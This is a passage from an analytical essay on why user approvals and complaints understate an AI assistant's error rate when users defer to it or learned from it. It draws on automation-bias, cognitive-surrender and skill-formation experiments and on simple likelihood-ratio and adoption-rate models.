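In an example of Barnett's, millions of people tell male chickens from female ones by the way the birds strut, and one woman, Dawn, does it by their head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a certain chicken female, and everyone else judges it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two verdicts equally likely. Without Dawn's verdict, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million used the strut method. Even if these people have never met or influenced one another, their verdicts count as one because they all apply the same method.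 The same reasoning covers the pupil, who applies the assistant's rule to the assistant's answer.

Her independence of mind can still help on other questions, since she may notice if the assistant adds up a column wrongly or contradicts a rule it taught her. Her approval can therefore have a ratio above 1 on those questions, even though its ratio on the deduction is 1.

On that question, the ratio could even fall below 1 if the assistant sometimes gave the correct rule, because she would reject it. But only a developer who knew what the assistant had taught her could treat her approval as a sign of error.

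The penalised filer's thumbs-up adds as little evidence as the trusting filer's. His later complaint does add evidence, because it was based on a letter from someone who had applied the law.

### Why an objection can outweigh many approvals

A likelihood ratio is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user objects to 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and approves the rest. The user then approves 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. An objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.30/0.05, or 6.

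If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a single approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 90% to about 92%. A single objection lowers it from 90% to 60%. If the users' errors are conditionally independent, it takes about six approvals to cancel one objection.

The difference arises because this user approves most answers, right or wrong. The developer can expect an approval 92.5% of the time, so receiving one should hardly change anyone's mind. A harsh critic who objected to 95% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones would reverse the pattern. An approval would then have a ratio of 14, and an objection only about 3.2.

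A user who defers completely to the AI approves everything, so their approval has a ratio of 1/1 and adds no evidence. A developer often cannot tell these users from those who judge for themselves. The table shows what happens if some users defer completely and the others behave like the user with the 30% and 5% objection rates.

| Share of users who defer | Ratio of an approval | Ratio of an objection | Approvals needed to cancel one objection |
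|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.36 | 6 | about 6 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 6 | about 13 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 6 | about 70 |
| 100% | 1 | no objections | not applicable |

When users defer to the AI, their approvals become less informative and objections become rarer, but each objection is still as strong evidence as before, because only users who did not defer object. Averaging all the ratings obscures this evidence. With 90% of users deferring, only 3% object to a wrong answer, so its approval rating is 97%, compared with 99.5% for a right one.

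The ratio stays at 6 only if the deferrers never object. If they sometimes object to an answer's tone or length, objections become weaker evidence of error too.

### A gauge that confirms itself

A developer might be reassured by the assistant's long record of approved answers. Philosophers have studied a similar inference since Jonathan Vogel described a driver named Roxanne in 2000. In Michael Titelbaum's account, Roxanne sees that her fuel gauge reads "full" and believes on that basis that the tank is full. She deduces from these two beliefs that the reading is correct. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable because, by her count, it has been right every time, though she has never looked in the tank.

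This way of confirming a source from its own output is called bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge or as justified if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge is reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank seems to meet that standard, and the remaining steps are ordinary deduction and induction. Yet the procedure seems unable to justify its conclusion. In 2002, Stewart Cohen raised a related problem for theories that allow people to gain knowledge from a source without first knowing that it is reliable. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that such reasoning involves a form of epistemic circularity, roughly meaning that it relies on the source to establish that the source is reliable.

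Roxanne would find a match every time whether her gauge was accurate or broken, so each match has a likelihood ratio of 1. A thousand matches together also have a ratio of 1, so they give no evidence about whether the gauge is accurate.

A user's belief can play the same role as Roxanne's second belief. The assistant answers that salaried employees can claim the deduction, the trusting filer believes it, and the developer records that the user agreed. The developer is less likely to notice the problem than Roxanne, who could see that she had consulted only one gauge. The developer's database lists answers alongside ratings from thousands of different people, with no sign that the answers determined the ratings. If all users deferred, the developer would record perfect agreement whether the assistant was right 90% or 50% of the time.

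The analogy no longer holds once users act on the answers. Even Roxanne would discover that her gauge was broken if her car ran out of fuel while the gauge read "half full". The penalised filer deferred completely to the assistant, but the tax authority had no reason to agree with it and corrected him by letter. For such a correction to reach the developer, the user has to notice the consequence, connect it with the assistant's answer and report it.

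Many errors will not lead to a penalty letter. Suppose the tax authority sends one to 20% of the people who wrongly claim the deduction and, by mistake, to 1% of those who rightly claim it. A letter is then strong evidence of an error, because it is 20 times as likely if the claim is wrong as if it is right. The absence of a letter is only weak evidence that the claim is right, with a ratio of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. If the assistant instead wrongly told people that they could not claim a deduction, they would pay too much tax, receive no penalty letter and perhaps never learn of the mistake.

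## How does deference to an AI get into what users report?

The trusting filer never decided to copy the tax assistant, but he sincerely gave its wrong answer a thumbs-up. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on people who receive advice from a machine. Together, these experiments cover most of the steps from a wrong answer to an approval like his.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or following an automated system instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the system missed it. In an *error of commission*, a person accepts something the system got wrong. The trusting filer makes an error of commission when he claims the deduction. He would make an error of omission if the assistant also failed to mention a relief for moving costs and he never looked for one.

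Users are even less likely to report omissions. Someone who doubts the answer about the deduction can object to a specific sentence, but nothing on the screen alerts them to a tax relief that the assistant left out.

Experts also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to less than 50%.

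### From a wrong answer to a missing complaint

For a wrong answer to produce a complaint, the user has to check it, the check has to expose the error, and the user has to bother to report it:

P(complaint) = P(user checks) × P(check exposes the error) × P(user reports it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of users check an answer, half of the checks expose the error, and 10% of the users who find it report it. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, 10 are then reported. If reporting were so easy that everyone who found an error reported it, the developer would receive 100 reports, and 900 wrong answers would still go unreported. Deference affects how often users check and how often a check exposes the error, and a better feedback button can't change either.

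People who already have an answer from an AI are less likely to check it because they see less reason to look for another. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which examines when people check what chatbots tell them, cites an experiment with medical questions in which people with access to an AI fact-checked significantly less. In another experiment it cites, some participants considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

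People have a reason to look further when they know that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens to that awareness in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so the AI they used almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask an AI for advice. In another, the advice appeared unrequested, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. When a wrong answer cost ten cents and declining cost nothing, people who saw the advice still declined only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people without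 it.

The questions were designed as traps, so a developer can't use these figures to estimate how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. They do suggest that having an answer available changes how much people think they need to know before they commit to one. Without the assistant, the trusting filer might have left the line on his tax return blank and phoned someone.

Users who do think further usually begin with the answer on the screen. The filer asks whether it makes sense that salaried employees can claim the deduction, rather than who can claim it, and he can probably think of a reason why it would. Psychologists call the influence of a starting point *anchoring*. It lowers the second factor because a check that begins with the assistant's answer is less likely to expose an error in it. If he then asks the assistant to explain the rule and finds the explanation convincing, he feels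 that he has two reasons to believe the answer, though both came from the assistant.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of double counting among professionals. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a sample of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities, with or without an AI's estimate, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

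The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3% but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

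A hospital might monitor such an AI by recording how far its radiologists disagree with it. Once the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the recorded disagreement would fall by almost a fifth, even though neither they nor the AI had become more accurate. In the part of the experiment where radiologists read the same patients several times, at least two weeks apart, their estimates moved towards the AI's only in sessions that displayed it. This fits deference to the displayed answer better than lasting learning.

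To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same person's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted a model of the form

final log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds from own reading

where the AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than they gave themselves. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. They reserve "automation bias" for the opposite case, in which *b* is larger than *d*, a narrower meaning than the usual one.

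The radiologists also made a mistake in the other direction. The model fitted best on the assumption that they treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came from the same X-ray. The paper's term for this is *signal dependence neglect*.

People can give an AI's estimate too little weight and still be misled by it when it draws on evidence they have already considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiologist notices a faint shadow and considers disease exactly as likely as not. The AI has picked up the same shadow. Taken alone, its estimate would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of disease, but for someone who has already considered the shadow, the ratio is only 1.1. She should therefore move from 50% to about 52%. If she treated the estimate as independent and gave it full weight, she would move to 80%. With a weight of 0.26, she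 moves to 59%, because 4 raised to the power 0.26 is about 1.43, and so she is still too confident despite discounting the AI heavily.

A radiologist could even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. If the disease is rare and she knows nothing else about the patient, an AI estimate of 30% should raise her own. But if she has already seen a suspicious mark and expected a higher figure, 30% should lower it. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher estimates on average with the AI than without it, whereas ideal reasoners would have lowered theirs.

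Those radiologists had years of training and an X-ray to look at. A taxpayer who has only the assistant's answer and explanation has much less to check them against. The AI in the experiment gave only probabilities, while a chatbot also gives arguments for its answers.

### What people do with deliberately wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people reacted to a chatbot designed to give some wrong answers. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.

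In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult ChatGPT as they worked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and an intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

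The figure of 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many of those who gave its wrong answer would probably have reached it on their own. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points. If it affected only those who opened the chat, their rate fell by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

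A user whom the AI persuaded to give up the right answer and a user who never had it will both approve the wrong one, so the difference hardly matters to a developer who reads the feedback.

The rates at which participants followed and overrode the chatbot also show how much evidence their reactions provided. The table gives the likelihood ratios of an acceptance and an override for the first experiment and for a later one with 450 people. In the later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it.

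| Participants who opened the chat | Overrode right answers | Overrode wrong answers | Ratio of an acceptance | Ratio of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.3% | 20.2% | 1.16 | 2.8 |
| Later experiment, no pay or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| Later experiment, pay and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.60 | 5.4 |

Without pay and feedback, the fact that a participant accepted an answer was very weak evidence that the chatbot was right. With them, participants became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. Few users of real chatbots get either pay or feedback. A user who overrides a wrong answer may also move on, and then the developer never learns of the disagreement.

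Wrong advice seems to leave people more confident than they would have been with no advice, so they may not feel the unease that might lead them to report an error. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% among people who worked alone and 77.0% among people with the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. They did, however, get more puzzles right when they felt more confident.

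The effect was more extreme for the film questions. In the experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence, access to AI advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Users who don't notice an error won't report one. Some will press the thumbs-up, and most will say nothing. If the developer calculates an error rate by dividing complaints by answers, silence and approval both count as successes. The developer then can't tell from the record whether a user checked the answer and found it right, accepted it without reading it, or would have said "I don't know" if the assistant had not been there.

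### Evidence that people distrust AI too much

Many other experiments have found people too reluctant to follow a machine. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the human do worse. If users generally reacted this way, developers would have to worry about too many complaints.

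More recent work found a similar result. In a preregistered experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that generated diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The more errors people observed, the less they used the AI.

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the X-ray experiment, about a similar experiment with fact-checkers. The fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information.

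Reporting an AI's errors may itself reduce trust in it. Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. In 18 of them, it had missed a face or put a box around something else. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes and believed that the system would learn from their corrections. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and rated it less accurate, even though everyone saw the same number of errors. Their trust was lower whether or not the system seemed to improve.

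### Visible errors and plausible errors

People who judge a machine harshly for the errors they notice can still accept errors they miss. Anyone can tell whether a box surrounds a face, and Dietvorst's participants learned how the forecasts had turned out, so errors in those tasks were easy to see. But few of the people who answered questions about film details could tell that the advice was wrong, and a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle looks right until one does the subtraction.

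An experiment that varied only whether people learned the truth would test this explanation better than comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to running one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were so hard that people in a trial run got only 47% right when choosing between two options. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, one at a time. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence the assistant still had.

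When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that, without feedback, an assistant's record made no difference to how persuasive it was. Participants relied heavily on the assistant at first, and their reliance fell only when feedback showed them that it was inaccurate.

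The penalised filer gets feedback of this kind too late for his rating, and the trusting filer may never get any.

Some users can also see errors that others miss. An accountant, for example, can easily tell that the answer about the deduction is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only when participants had been confident in their own answers beforehand. People who start without a view of their own apparently find false arguments about as persuasive as true ones.

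Anthis and colleagues found that errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use of an AI significantly more than errors on hard ones, though they had expected them to. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that visible errors damage trust most, because mistakes on easy tasks should be more obvious. Both kinds of error may have been visible, since people can compare a diagram with what they asked for however hard it was to draw. The experiment did not test that explanation, and it leaves open how much visibility matters once people have noticed an error at all.

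If the explanation is broadly right, complaints give a developer a distorted picture of which errors the system makes. Suppose, again for illustration, that the tax assistant makes 40 addition errors and 60 misstatements of the law. If users report half of the addition errors and 5% of the misstatements, the developer receives 20 complaints about addition and 3 about law. Fixing the addition errors would cut complaints by 87% but total errors by only 40%. It would also remove the mistakes that might have made users more careful about the rest.

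Users who notice errors may also stop using the assistant, as participants in the diagram experiment did. An accountant who catches it misstating the law might send one correction and then stop using it. The developer then gets no further corrections from her, while the trusting filer, who didn't notice the error, keeps asking questions and approving the answers.

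## What can people who learned a subject from the AI still notice?

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment moved towards the AI's estimates only while those estimates were on the screen. But the pupil learned tax rules from the assistant, so it still influences her when she judges an answer alone.

Learning a subject from an AI system can make someone a worse checker in two ways. She can pick up the system's specific errors, as the pupil did with the deduction. She may also not learn to find errors, because the assistant did the work that would have taught her. Either problem can occur without the other. A bookkeeper who believes one false rule may be excellent at spotting other mistakes, while a beginner may be unable to spot any even though she has no false beliefs. But learning from an AI can also make someone a better checker, since most of what an accurate system teaches is true.

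### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and a majority of one colour meant the patient had the disease. Participants first practised applying this rule. Some then saw a label from a simulated AI above each image. The labels were always wrong on images with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right on all others, so the AI's error was systematic, like the tax assistant's error about the deduction.

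In the first experiment, 169 students judged 60 images, including ten of these 40/60 images. Students with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten wrong, while students without it got 0.7 wrong. The gap is 0.59 standard deviations (*d* = 0.59). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The second experiment, with 199 people, continued after the researchers switched the AI off. While it was on, participants who saw its labels misjudged 35% of the 40/60 images, compared with 6% for those who worked alone throughout. Once it was off, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off. Another group in that experiment worked alone first and misjudged only 7%, but their error rate rose to 37% when the AI was switched on.

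Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have learned the AI's error, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on its labels. Carelessness alone fits the results poorly, because it should also have caused errors on images with 60% dark cells. Those images were as far from an even split as the ones the AI had mislabelled, but participants misjudged only 1% to 2% of them after the AI was turned off. Participants also applied the AI's error to evenly split images, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such images in line with its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet (*d* = 0.61).

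Even so, most judgements of the 40/60 images were right once the AI was off, and people seem to have differed greatly in how much of the AI's error they had absorbed. If everyone in the third experiment had been 33% likely to misjudge each of the ten images, the standard deviation of individual error rates would have been about 15 percentage points, rather than the observed 38. Some participants had apparently become much like the pupil, while others could still have caught the AI's error.

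Each experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the errors would last for months. But these participants knew the correct rule and had the evidence in front of them, while the pupil has neither when she judges the answer about the deduction.

### What warnings change

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is not enough to keep people from learning them. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether an explicit warning at the start would help. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of image that the AI always mislabelled. The figures for the second experiment average two subgroups of about the same size.

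| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
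| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but the AI was never on | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors in every experiment, but the benefit varied. In the first experiment, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, the warned group's error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning worked. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's rate either, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the first two experiments, warnings had no significant effect on how participants classified the evenly split images.

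In the first experiment, participants who had received no information came closest when estimating how often the AI had been wrong. Their average estimate was 22%, and the true figure was 17%. Yet they made the most errors. Similarly, a tax assistant's users might know that about one answer in ten is wrong without knowing that the answer about the deduction is one of them.

### Gradual drift towards a biased AI

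In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how people's judgements change as they use a biased AI. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The right answer was "more sad" exactly half the time. The researchers had trained an AI on the answers of earlier participants, who chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and the AI chose it 65% of the time.

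Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. Their first answers were blind judgements, so deference to the AI's answer on the same trial can't explain a change in them. Participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before meeting the AI. In their first answers, they chose it 56.3% of the time across the 300 trials (*d* = 0.84) and 61.4% of the time in the last block. A group that saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not drift significantly. Part of the difference came from the AI's stronger bias and part from how people regarded it, because participants drifted less when the researchers presented the AI as another person.

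In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, again answering before they saw the algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always right, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and the third was off by just as much on average, but in both directions. After using the algorithm that overestimated, participants overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start (*d* = 0.28). The algorithm that erred in both directions caused no significant bias.

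The effect of the overestimating algorithm was small compared with its error, but it grew with use. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with that algorithm, and their bias increased by about 5 points on average. People also believed that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. A developer therefore can't reliably identify users like the pupil by asking how much the assistant has influenced their views.

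### Skills that never form

Vicente and Matute's participants could do the task before they used the AI, and some of them learned an error from its labels. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested almost the opposite situation, in which people lacked a skill and used an AI that could give them correct answers. In the experiment, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model that could still write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Developers who had used the assistant scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.74) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

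The quiz covered debugging, code reading and the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code that an AI has written. According to Engineer's Codex, a software blog, the gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute the advantage of the group that worked without AI to encountering errors and resolving them alone. An assistant that prevents a learner's mistakes also removes this practice.

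How people used the assistant seems to matter. Developers who asked for explanations, or otherwise tried to understand the code, fell into three groups with average scores of 65% to 86%, while the three groups that relied on the assistant more passively averaged 24% to 39%. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better or keener learners.

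Other experiments measured abilities needed to find errors, but not error-finding itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built more accurate games but knew much less about their own code when questioned (*d* > 0.80). Students who knew more about programming at the start built better games with the chatbot, but with the agent, novices did as well as experts. An AI developer who sees only the finished work therefore can't tell which of the agent's users could check it.

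*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials that tested how well people later solve problems alone. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Students with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that neither group could use AI for. Students whose chatbot gave hints rather than solutions improved even more in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In a smaller trial by Barcaui (2025), people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

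Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. Those who asked may already have been worse at the puzzles.

Together, these trials make it likely that people who let an AI do the work learn less. The evidence on finding errors is weaker, because it comes mainly from one quiz that 52 people took immediately after a short session. All the participants were learning something new, so the results don't show whether an accountant who already knows tax law would get worse at spotting errors by using an AI assistant every day.

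### Cheap copying and what a group knows

Learning from an AI may do little for a population's knowledge, even if it is a sensible choice for each person. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found a version of this problem in 1988 when he compared people who study the world themselves with people who copy others.

Suppose taxpayers who study the law answer questions correctly 80% of the time, but would give up as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. Studying then has a net value of 60. Taxpayers can instead copy an answer that a randomly chosen person gave last year. Copying takes no effort, but each year the law changes on one question in ten, which makes the old answers to those questions wrong.

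If everyone else studies, a copier is right 72% of the time (90% of 80%). That is more than the net value of studying, so people begin to copy. As more people copy, more answers become copies of copies, and fewer people notice when the law changes. Copying becomes less accurate until copiers are right only 60% of the time and are no better off than people who study. A third of the taxpayers then still study. Everyone is exactly as well off as when nobody could copy, but the average taxpayer is right about 67% of the time instead of 80%.

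*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to a simulation of this kind. People can study the world, copy another person or learn from the AI. The AI learns from the whole population and is right as often as the average person was one step earlier. For the taxpayers in the example, consulting such an AI would be no better on average than copying a random person, so it would not change the final balance.

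The simulation gave the same result. In the long run, about 58% of the population knew the best current behaviour, with or without the AI. Collins and colleagues subtract a penalty for studying from a person's chance of success, which is why knowledge stays level in their model but falls in the tax example.

Only the people who study could tell the developer that the assistant's answer is out of date. In the model, each of them has a reason to stop studying as long as copying benefits them more. Collins and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which using the AI weakens people's ability to learn for themselves, as the programming experiment suggests it might.

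But the AI in that model draws only on what the population knows. A real tax assistant can draw on the tax code and specialists' work, so its answers may reflect far more knowledge than its average user has. If they do, learning from it can raise users' overall knowledge even when few of them study the law.

### How learning can improve a checker

The pupil has learned hundreds of rules from the assistant, and most of them are true. Unlike a novice, who has nothing to compare the assistant's answers with, she can notice when an answer contradicts one of these rules.

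There is some evidence that using an accurate AI improves people's own judgement. In the experiment with moving dots, the accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (*d* = 0.32), even though they answered before seeing its estimate. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only that algorithm improved by about 3.6 points on average. Fan also describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 participants' later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. It was concentrated among participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

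Neither experiment tested whether the people who improved would catch more of an AI's mistakes. They probably would catch more of some kinds, since someone who knows more true things can recognise more false ones. How much this helps depends on which mistakes the AI still makes.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the tax assistant gives 100 wrong answers. Sixty are slips that it would not repeat if asked again, and 40 are systematic errors that it also taught the pupil. A novice objects to 10% of wrong answers of either kind, mostly because they sound odd. The pupil objects to half of the slips and none of the systematic errors. Overall, she catches 30 errors and the novice catches 10, but four of the novice's 10 are systematic errors. If all 100 errors were systematic, the novice would still catch 10 and the pupil none. At these rates, the pupil catches more errors than the novice only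 if slips make up more than a fifth of the total.

### Systematic errors and other sources

Users can catch slips more easily than systematic errors, because slips disagree with the assistant's other answers while systematic errors match what it has taught them. The dots experiment fits this reasoning. Two algorithms made equally large errors, but people absorbed a bias only from the one whose errors always pointed the same way.

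A systematic error can still conflict with other things the learner knows. The pupil may have learned from the assistant that the deduction exists to offset a tax that only self-employed people pay. She may then wonder why the assistant also told her that salaried employees can claim it. A well-taught learner therefore has some chance of finding even an error that the assistant always makes, but she has to connect the two lessons, and the assistant may offer a convincing explanation if she asks.

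Another source of knowledge helps more reliably. A textbook or a course taught by a tax lawyer would give the pupil a version of the rule that did not come from the assistant. She would still have to notice that the two versions conflict and decide which to believe. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that people often fail to use what they know. Their participants had learned the correct rule from the instructions and could see the cells for themselves, yet many accepted the AI's wrong labels and kept making the same error afterwards.

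The other source also has to be independent of the assistant on the question at hand. If someone on a tax forum had copied the wrong rule from the assistant, their reply would only make the pupil more confident in it.

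## How much error can dependent reports hide?

Users who defer to an AI system, or who learned the subject from it, accept some of its wrong answers. A developer who calculates the system's error rate from these users' reports will miss those errors. The number of errors missed depends on the *adoption rate*, the share of the system's errors that its users accept as correct.

### The apparent error rate

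Let *e* be the system's true error rate and α the adoption rate (in the earlier network model, α stood for something else). If users object to every wrong answer that they do not accept, and never object to a right one, then

apparent error rate = *e*(1 − α).

Suppose the tax assistant gets 20% of questions wrong and its users accept 60% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong. Users accept 120 of these and object to the other 80, so the developer calculates an error rate of 8%.

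The developer can't work backwards from the 8% without knowing α. Very different assistants would produce the same figure:

| True error rate | Adoption rate α | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 8% |

The higher adoption rates are plausible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers.

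Comparisons between two versions of a system can mislead in the same way. If a new version is wrong 24% of the time but sounds more convincing, so that users accept 75% of its errors, its apparent error rate is 6%. The developer sees the apparent rate fall by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, while the true rate has risen by a fifth, from 20% to 24%.

Real users also stay silent about some errors they notice, which lowers the apparent error rate further, and they object to some right answers, which raises it. If they object to a share *f* of right answers, the apparent rate becomes *e*(1 − α) + (1 − *e*)*f*. With *f* at 15%, the original assistant would receive 80 justified objections and 120 unjustified ones. Its apparent error rate would then equal its true rate of 20%, and a developer who checked only the total against an audit might wrongly conclude that users were good at spotting errors.

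The adoption rate is also an average, and some errors are easier for users to notice than others. For the deduction, the adoption rate among people like the trusting filer and the pupil is 1, so the error rate estimated from their reports on that question is zero.

### When annotators see the AI's labels

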